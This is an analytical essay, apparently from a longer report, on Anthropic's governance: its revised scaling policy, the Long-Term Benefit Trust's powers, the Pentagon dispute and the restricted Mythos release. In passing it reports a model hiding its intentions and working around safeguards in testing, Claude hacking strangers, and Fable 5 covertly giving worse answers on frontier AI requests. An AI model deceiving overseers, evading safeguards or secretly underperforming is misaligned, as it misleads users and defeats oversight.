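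The argument also proves less than Anthropic needs, because it works best against an indefinite pause. A company that stops for three months still has its researchers, its models and most of its customers, so Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to wait for a limited time. It could probably have afforded the wait, too. In October 2026 it had about $131 billion on hand and quarterly costs of about $17.5 billion. If a pause halved its revenue and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter and could cover those losses for more than three years. Its contracts for computing power will raise its costs, so the money would run out sooner, but it would still cover a few months. Version 3.0 no longer includes the promise to arrange the company's finances for a pause.

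The harm from one more dangerous model also depends on the kind of danger. If a rival already sells a model that helps people build weapons, a second one may add little. But each lab adds its own risk of an accident. If two labs each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.75%, nearly twice the risk from one lab. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by describing a situation in which others go ahead and Anthropic isn't "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". That could be true of misuse, but it is much harder to believe about loss of control.

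Karnofsky makes a better defence. He says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 mainly because the old policy was distorting the company's work, not because of politics. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards by then without slowing down drastically, possibly for years. Because crossing a threshold would have been so damaging, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation. He also expects staff to work harder towards goals they can reach.

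He is right that people judge badly when the honest answer would stop their company's work. But any rule with serious consequences creates that pressure, and Anthropic could have relieved it by letting someone else judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, instead of removing the consequence. His account also means that Anthropic kept the promise while the safeguards were manageable and gave it up when it began to look burdensome.

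### What other companies' clauses allow

Anthropic's competitors had already included clauses in their frameworks that took rivals' behaviour into account. The table compares these 2025 clauses with three versions of Anthropic's.

| Framework | When the company may do less | What it still promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | To consult governments and explain itself publicly where possible |
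| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | To press the US government for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To announce the change, check that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
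| Anthropic, February 2026 | Any time it lacks a clear lead and can't show that all close rivals are safe | ASL-3 protections and regular Risk Reports |

As written, OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three companies' recent ones, because it applies only after a rival has released something and requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain better than that rival's. Google DeepMind described some of its strongest protections as recommendations for the whole industry a year before Anthropic did the same. Anthropic's 2026 policy is closest to Google DeepMind's, but adds a promise to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead. Keeping that promise would be a sacrifice, since a leader has the most to lose by waiting.

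According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If labs knew everything about each other, the two policies would often lead to the same result. In practice, labs know little about each other's unreleased models, and under the new policy that uncertainty favours going ahead.

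A promise that depends on rivals can still constrain a lab, and can even work better than an unconditional one. In the earlier example of two labs in a race where second place is worth $100 billion, suppose that releasing immediately carries a 10% risk of ruin. If one lab promises to wait no matter what, its rival can expect $576 billion from going ahead and $550 billion from waiting, so it goes ahead. If the lab promises to wait only as long as its rival does, the rival can expect $495 billion from going ahead, which is less than the $550 billion from waiting, so it does better to wait.

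For this to work, each lab must be able to see what the other is doing, and must wait until it learns that the other has gone ahead. Anthropic's promise has the opposite default when a rival is close, so if two labs adopted it and neither could check on the other, both would go ahead. More rivals make coordination harder. If Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each of four safe competitors, it would have such evidence about all four only 24% of the time. Karnofsky accepts most of this. He sees the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions, with small benefits and small downsides, and thinks a real solution to the coordination problem would need a different mechanism.

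### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund at GovAI initially disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an openly weaker policy to a promise to pause that Anthropic would use an exception to avoid keeping. But they expect a report admitting to unacceptable risk to cause much less alarm than a pause would have, and they note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own performance. They suggest modest commitments that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

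Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep its promise to pause, but thinks it should still face consequences because people relied on that promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. When someone complained in an earlier discussion that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that they were very clear and called such criticism lazy. Mowshowitz now wants the company to stop using the word "commitment" and to describe its intentions instead. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at significant cost.

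Anthropic's defenders correctly point out that the policy's text always reserved the company's right to revise it, but this is a weak defence because the company let people believe something stronger and benefited from it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers the new policy an improvement, concedes that the 2023 wording and many staff statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He says this showed poor judgment, including his own. Something similar had happened with the belief that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier, but there was no public document to compare with the company's actions in that case.

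Anthropic also raised $30 billion in February 2026, the month it dropped the promise. The timing alone does not show that investors asked for the change or that Anthropic made it to please them. Karnofsky had been working on it for a year, and Thomas says drafts close to the final version had circulated among staff for at least three months. But a company that might have to stop training for years is worth less than one that won't have to, and its executives know this without being told by investors. When a critic asked whether Anthropic had used the earlier commitments to attract safety-minded investors, Thomas declined to comment on internal fundraising considerations.

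## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and its power over the board

Under Anthropic's rewritten RSP, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy usually decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect most of the board. The trustees own no shares, so they lose no money if a delay costs investors billions. They are therefore best placed to insist on caution, if they have the power to do so and are willing to use it.

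### The 2023 design

Anthropic had planned something like the trust from the start. According to its 2023 announcement, its first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect a director in 2023. In the meantime, lawyers looked for weaknesses in the plan. When the Series C round closed in May 2023, the company gave the trust a new class of shares, Class T, with almost no financial value but the power to elect and remove directors.

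Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, describe its powers in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. The last step was due by 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first, and the trust became entitled to elect a majority in November 2024. In this one respect, fundraising strengthened the check on management by bringing it forward two and a half years.

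Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, after consulting the directors and the chief executive. They can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major steps, such as a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes, which requires five calendar days' notice.

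The trustees can't veto an ordinary release, set a safety budget or dismiss an executive. To stop a model, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace the ones they had elected and hope the new ones voted differently. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions. The published design gives it no general power to do so, so it would probably have to act through its directors. The RSP does give the trust one narrow veto, over Risk Reports that rely heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous anyway.

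Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the trust to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted the trustees to deal with extreme cases, such as making sure executives protected models from theft by states instead of racing to be first to market. Less than three years later, the company turned that level of security into a recommendation for the whole industry.

Enforcing the trust is also difficult. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties, but the LTBT is a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public can't, even though the trust's purpose is to benefit humanity. Most of those who could take action against overly timid trustees therefore stand to gain from that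 timidity.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors elected by the trust have the same balancing duty as the other directors. The company's original 2021 certificate of incorporation defined the public purpose they must weigh as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. A board could justify a quick release or a long delay under either wording.

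Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. The software company SoftwareSeni puts the minimum at 2% of the shares or $2 million in stock. The $2 million option applies only to listed companies, so before the listing a plaintiff would have needed about $19 billion of Anthropic's shares at the May 2026 valuation. At the listing price, about 24,000 shares are enough. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because Delaware law protects directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

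The law therefore gives directors little reason to be cautious. Anthropic designed the trust to give them one. Directors who want to keep their seats have to satisfy the trustees as well as the investors.

### Who could have overridden the trustees

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's announcement mentioned these "failsafe" provisions but gave no percentages. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, obtained the certificate of incorporation from Delaware and published the percentages in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* in June 2024. Stockholders could use either of two routes to change the trust, and both became harder in November 2025.

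| Route | Whose approval it needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Single vote | All voting stock, excluding Class T | 75% | 85% |

Three quarters of the board also had to approve such a change to the certificate. On a five-seat board, that means four directors, including at least two of the three elected by the trust.

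The separate votes gave the founders a veto. If the seven co-founders held equal stakes, any two of them could have blocked a change after November 2025, since the other five would have held only 71% of the founders' stock. Holders of more than half the Series A shares could also have blocked it. Series A investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety.

Outside investors could have bypassed the founders only by winning 85% in the single vote. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest corporate backers, would have been of little help because they probably held mostly non-voting shares, and the count excluded non-voting preferred stock. Excluding that stock also made it easier for other shareholders to block a change. If 30% of all shares had no vote, a group would have needed only 10.5% of the company to control 15% of the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show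 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities, which may have given the founders' side some extra votes.

Each funding round weakened that protection a little. Anthropic sold about 7.9% of the company in February 2026 and 6.7% in May. If all the new shares carried votes, a group with 17% of the votes before the two rounds would have had about 14.6% afterwards, just too few to block the single vote. It is unclear how close the founders came to that threshold, because the certificate doesn't show who held which shares.

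So investors would have struggled to override the trust alone, but could have done it much more easily with the founders' support. This is a serious weakness in a body meant to check management, because the most likely conflict over safety is one in which the trustees want to delay a release and both the chief executive and investors want to go ahead.

Companies without votes can still apply pressure through the terms of their funding. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Trustees who insisted on a long delay could put that money at risk even if no stockholder challenged their authority.

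It is unclear whether the 85% rule still applied just before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the anonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) examined the certificate as amended by Anthropic in September 2026 and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. The writer concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. Morley and colleagues had written that the trust agreement and the certificate used the same amendment procedures, so the old thresholds may have survived in the trust agreement. The listing then introduced new rules that let the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

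### Slow appointments and a change of expertise

The trust was supposed to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, until May 2024. Stein-Perlman could find no explanation for the delay. The trustees later elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, as loops infers by elimination, former White House official Chris Liddell. *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026) reports, and Anthropic confirms, that directors chosen by the trust became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board. They then held four of the seven seats.

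By then, the trust had been entitled to appoint a majority of the board for 17 months. During that time, Amodei decided to seek money from Gulf governments, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with both decisions, and there is no public sign that they objected. But if they had wanted to resist, they would have had fewer directors on the board than the rules allowed them to appoint.

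The trustees' majority lasted a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and the trust hadn't replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat, but they left it empty for at least four months while the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

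The trustees have changed almost completely since 2023:

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the development charity Evidence Action | From 2023, gone by October 2026 |
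| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | From 2023, gone by October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | Until August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

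Christiano was the only one of the nine known mainly for technical research on AI safety, and he left before the trust had elected a second director. The later appointments reflect different concerns. Anthropic emphasised national security when it announced Fontaine, and when it announced Cuéllar, Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition. Anthropic (2026) stressed the effects of AI on workers and economies when it appointed Bernanke. The prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but the list of names supports Mowshowitz's view that the trust looks like a good-governance body and not an AI safety body.

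The lack of an AI specialist among the trustees isn't necessarily a fault. Their main job is to choose directors, and people who have run a central bank or a large scientific project know how institutions fail. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. But to decide when to replace a director over safety, the trustees have to judge whether a technical argument for releasing a model is sound. The company usually writes that argument, and without a specialist of their own, the trustees depend more on its account.

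Cuéllar's departure raises a different problem, because he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees can't own a stake in the company while they serve, but the prospect of a senior job there could also affect their judgment. Nothing suggests that it affected Cuéllar's. A waiting period between the two jobs would be an easy safeguard, but the trust's rules are private, so it is unknown whether they include one.

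KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from having an independent committee for nominations and governance. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. KSL also reports that Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

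### The charge that the trust is powerless

Before he saw the certificate, Stein-Perlman argued on AI Lab Watch that the trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently change or abolish it with a large enough majority, and a few big investors might be able to assemble one. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how large that majority had to be. He added that the threat of such a vote could be enough to stop the trustees from doing anything investors disliked. He suspected that Anthropic kept the details private because they would look bad.

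The certificate resolved part of this. The thresholds were high from November 2025, and excluding non-voting stock made it less likely that Amazon and Google could take over. Stein-Perlman later called the thresholds "super reasonable", but only tentatively, because he couldn't work out who held the votes. He had also worried about the clause letting stockholders enforce the trust. Someone independent of Anthropic told him the clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but he hadn't verified this.

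But the certificate confirmed another of his complaints. Anthropic had told the public that an override would take "sufficiently large supermajorities", but simple majorities of three groups were enough until November 2025. The trust agreement remained private. The trust also appears to be party to a private voting agreement, which loops notes could require it to appoint directors in certain ways. If so, the right to elect four directors might give the trust much less power than it seems to.

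Morley and colleagues defend the override as a balance between commitment and flexibility. Nobody had tried this structure before, and a handful of trustees who choose their own successors could become negligent or pursue their own aims. Stockholders would then need a way to correct them, and the majority required to do so grows as the technology becomes more powerful. Anthropic likewise called the trust an experiment and said that such things are rarely right on the first try.

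This is a good argument for having an override, and Stein-Perlman accepts that some other group should perhaps have power over the trust. But it doesn't justify keeping the thresholds secret, because publishing them wouldn't have made it any harder for stockholders to remove a bad trustee. Morley and colleagues also had a professional interest in the design, and they wrote before the trust had elected anyone.

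A more practical reason for the override is that it reassures investors. The trust already alarmed some of them, and one that nobody could ever remove would have alarmed them more and might have made shares harder to sell. Anthropic probably had to include the override to raise outside capital while keeping the trust.

### Evidence of a power nobody has openly used

The trustees have never publicly removed a director or opposed a release. Defenders can argue that this is because management takes care not to provoke them, while critics can argue that the trust is powerless, and a quiet record is likely in either case. Suppose an observer thinks the trust is equally likely to be effective or powerless, and expects to see no open conflict 80% of the time if it is effective and 90% if it is powerless. After seeing none, the observer should lower the chance that the trust is effective only from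 50% to about 47%.

The Financial Times has reported that trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. Anthropic did at first restrict the model to selected users, at a commercial cost, so the trustees' advice agreed with the company's decision. The report shows that the trustees take an interest in individual releases, which is more than Anthropic's 2023 announcement led people to expect.

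The report is much weaker evidence that the trustees can restrain management. Anthropic had its own reasons to hold Mythos back, including the damage to its reputation if criminals had used the model. For the report to count as evidence of the trustees' power, someone would have to show that executives planned a wider release and changed their minds because of the trustees. An internal plan dated before the trustees gave their advice would help, as would an account from an executive who disagreed with them.

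The trustees would also show some independence if they elected a director whom Amodei opposed, or declined to re-elect one who always sided with him. They could also refuse to approve a Risk Report and publish their reasons. A trustee who resigned in protest would show that the trust had failed in that instance, but also that its members were willing to disagree. The best public evidence so far is how the trustees have handled the powers they clearly have, and they have repeatedly left seats empty. The reasons may be innocent, since few suitable people are free of conflicts with a company that does business across the whole economy. Still, trustees who expected to need a majority would have had good reason to fill those seats sooner.

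Even a full board might not be enough in a crisis. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy investor pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left. Anthropic's trustees could likewise replace directors within the rules, but the new board would still need researchers willing to stay and investors or lenders willing to keep paying for compute.

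## Three decisions that cost Anthropic business

The trustees have never openly forced Anthropic to give anything up, so the evidence for its caution must come from its executives' own choices. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The three decisions usually cited as proof are keeping the first Claude private in 2022, refusing the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, and restricting the Mythos model that spring.

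### The Claude that Anthropic kept private in 2022

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that the model awed the staff and that Dario Amodei knew releasing it could make the company famous and rich. He held it back for internal safety testing instead. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off an investment boom. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

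Amodei has given two reasons for waiting to deploy the model. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, he said the company wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was, or whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV in February 2026, he stressed the race and said the world had probably "gained a few months". He gave these explanations later, but Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of deploying it.

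He puts the delay at roughly six months, and ChatGPT appeared about halfway through. The race had started by then, so only the first half of the delay can have held it off. Anthropic may have spent the last three months on more safety testing, or on the ordinary work of turning a research model into a product.

Perrigo estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks it probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo's estimate is plausible. OpenAI was worth about $22 billion more than Anthropic in spring 2023, so if an earlier launch had closed even a tenth of that gap, the delay cost $2.2 billion. But OpenAI was already much larger and had Microsoft's money, and a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve as many users as ChatGPT attracted. Amodei couldn't have known how popular a chatbot would be, so he probably expected to give up less than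 he did.

There are no public reports of investors pressing Anthropic to release the model. The company had raised little by later standards, and some of its early backers, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, cared about AI safety. The delay didn't deter later investors.

The benefit to the world is harder to judge. Some people in the field suspected that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because its staff had heard about Claude. If so, keeping Claude private achieved less than it seemed to. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected waiting was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

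Anthropic let a competitor go first at the start of the boom and still overtook it in revenue, which is some evidence against the winner-take-all premise.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

In summer 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said neither prohibition had affected any current operation.

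*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) bases its account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon on a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web, the government had never before applied that label to an American company. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had already told other federal agencies to stop using them.

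*Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) puts the contract at only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The designation was a much bigger threat, because Hegseth said it would bar every government contractor from using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that he had no such authority outside defence contracts. *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (Reuters, 2026) gives annualised revenue of about $19 billion at the time, roughly 80% of it, or $15 billion, from business customers. If a tenth of that business had left, Anthropic would have lost $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the full value of the contract.

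Losses on that scale never appeared in Anthropic's total revenue. Annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk, and accepted its argument that the risk lay in Anthropic's ability to influence its own models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary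 "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

#### What the investors wanted

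Investors mostly wanted a settlement. Reuters reports that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors, and that some shareholders approached their own contacts in the administration. Investors told Anthropic they still supported it, but some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonised officials he should have cultivated, and one person briefed on the matter called the situation "an ego and diplomacy problem".

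Few of Anthropic's investors defended the company in public. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia did write to Hegseth about the designation, in a letter that avoided naming Anthropic. But one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for silence.

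Mathews interviewed six investors in the company and found them divided. Jacques Tohme, of the investment firm Amerocap, disagreed with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable, of 3 Comma Capital, expected a "net positive" and said the refusal was right even if it turned out to be a loss. None of these reports describes an investor threatening to withdraw money, and in May investors invested another $65 billion.

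Anthropic also had commercial reasons to refuse. Some investors told Reuters that by March Amodei couldn't be seen to give in without alienating important employees and the many consumers who had started using Claude because of his stance. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic had its best day ever for new users. Amodei may also have expected the Pentagon to back down. An official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

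It isn't clear how much the two sides disagreed about actual uses of Claude. Defence officials said the prohibitions were unnecessary because the prohibited uses were already illegal. The day after Anthropic refused, OpenAI agreed to a classified deal that it said had the same limits. Anthropic wanted explicit exceptions in its contract, which would protect the company if the law or the government's reading of it changed. That was reasonable, but it means the dispute was as much about who decides how Claude may be used as about the uses themselves.

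#### A limit on use

The dispute tested whether Anthropic would limit how a customer used its models, but refusing didn't require the company to build them more slowly. On the day Hegseth delivered his demand, Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without its earlier unconditional promise to pause. Axios called the softening a remarkable reversal for a company that had presented itself as the industry's conscience.

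The two events had separate causes, since Holden Karnofsky had been working on the policy for a year. Still, Anthropic defended a restriction that directly threatened about 1% of its revenue and gave up one that could have caused it to lose its place at the frontier. A company that believes the winner-take-all premise would make the same choice, because it could find other customers but could not regain its lead.

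### The limited release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. It offered the model to selected technology partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, says Anthropic wanted defenders to prepare for the model's hacking abilities before less responsible developers could match them. The Next Web reports that in internal tests Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the restriction.

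The restriction lasted about two months. In June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, saying that new guardrails would prevent misuse of its dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to list its shares.

The revenue Anthropic gave up depends on how many customers would have paid for Mythos. If a general release in April would have raised revenue by a tenth, the nine-week delay cost about $800 million at the company's May revenue rate. Investors didn't seem to mind, and the May funding round went ahead while the restriction was still in force.

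Critics have suggested less noble reasons for the Claude Mythos delay. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* describes the theory that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a wide release. Anthropic did show signs of strain that month. Fortune (2026) reported that it had tested removing its coding tool Claude Code from the $20 monthly plan for about 2% of new sign-ups. It had also reportedly begun charging business customers by usage, which one analyst thought could triple heavy users' bills.

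A shortage doesn't explain the details very well, though. A company that was only rationing chips would probably sell access to the highest bidders, but Anthropic chose partners who could fix vulnerable software. It also seems to have still been short of capacity when it released Fable 5, since it bought expensive computing power at short notice the following quarter. However, if the shortage meant Anthropic couldn't have served everyone who wanted Mythos in April, it gave up less than $800 million by restricting access.

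Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. An article carried by TPI Media Group noted that awe at Anthropic's technology helps its business and would make its shares more attractive. In *Security expert* (2026), a security expert told the Washington Examiner that the warnings were hype meant to help the company corner the market. Anthropic gained from the attention, and it could have restricted the model quietly. But it had to tell outsiders something if it wanted them to start repairing their software. Analytics Insight reports that testers sometimes saw the model hide its intentions or work around safeguards. That would be an unusual thing to advertise, although a frightening model can also seem powerful.

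Safety best explains who got access and what Anthropic said it was waiting for. Publicity may explain why it announced the decision so prominently. The two motives are compatible, and the evidence so far doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held the model back if doing so had impressed nobody.

The restriction also applied only to customers, so it didn't by itself stop Anthropic's own researchers from using the model. A company that counts on AI to speed up its research loses sales by keeping its best model in-house, but its research doesn't necessarily slow down. The research could even go faster, because more chips would be left for experiments.

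Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card that the model would give worse answers when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development. Users couldn't tell when this was happening. Fortune reports that researchers and developers objected within hours. If the precaution was meant to slow dangerous research by others, it also slowed companies trying to catch up with Anthropic.

On 12 June, a few days after the June release, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Anthropic lost business from that withdrawal too, but it didn't choose it as it chose to restrict Mythos, so the withdrawal isn't evidence of whether the company is willing to make sacrifices.

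### Amodei's list and Nathan Calvin's

Amodei's claim about forgone revenue links to a long reply he wrote in October 2026 to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft of a federal AI bill and asked, in effect, what kind of company it was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply and summarises both men's lists.

Amodei limited himself to the previous year, which leaves out the 2022 delay. He listed:

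- support for California's SB 53 and other state laws when regulation was unpopular;
- very strong filters against biological weapons;
- the delay of Mythos;
- an essay on AI policy;
- the clash with the Pentagon;
- support for export controls on chips;
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China;
- detailed safety reports;
- a 5% contribution of stock to a public benefit fund.

He wrote that these were commercially costly and "far outweigh" Calvin's examples. Calvin had nine, which fall into three groups according to how Amodei answered them:

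| Calvin's examples | Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude leading 26% of the company's AI development | This is ordinary business, and it came before his call to slow the frontier |
| Dropping the unconditional promise to pause, and adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used internally | The company needs the flexibility |
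| A letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration after Claude hacked strangers, the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better, but some mistakes are inevitable |

Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list came at substantial cost and doesn't think any was a nefarious scheme. He says that in several cases legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to act as it did. If so, Anthropic would have had to make some of those choices anyway.

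Amodei's answer about ordinary business seems the weakest, because Calvin was complaining that Anthropic's ordinary business is to speed up AI. But Calvin's examples don't refute the claim about revenue, because a company can spend heavily on winning and still turn some customers away. Amodei's list is mostly about income and political favour, while much of Calvin's is about speed.

That difference shows that only half of Amodei's claim is sound. Anthropic has clearly given up revenue several times. It lost sales by refusing Chinese-owned customers, and its biological filters annoyed some legitimate users. Its support for export controls angered chip suppliers, as Amodei told the interviewer quoted by NDTV, though the same controls hold back Chinese competitors. The stock contribution may be the most expensive item. If it amounts to 5% of the company, it was worth about $48 billion at the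 May valuation. But giving away shares dilutes the owners and doesn't delay any models.

There is much less evidence that Anthropic has repeatedly given up its lead. Of the nine items, only Mythos involved holding back a leading model. The 2022 Claude is an earlier example, and Hvylya, retelling a TIME investigation, describes a third. In February 2025 a controlled trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the company's testing team spent hours studying the results but still weren't sure the model was safe, and Anthropic held it back for ten days.

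These delays add up to a little over eight months in four years, most of it in 2022. Each time, Anthropic withheld a finished model from customers, but there is no sign that it stopped work on the next one. Amodei has said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

### When restraint pays for itself

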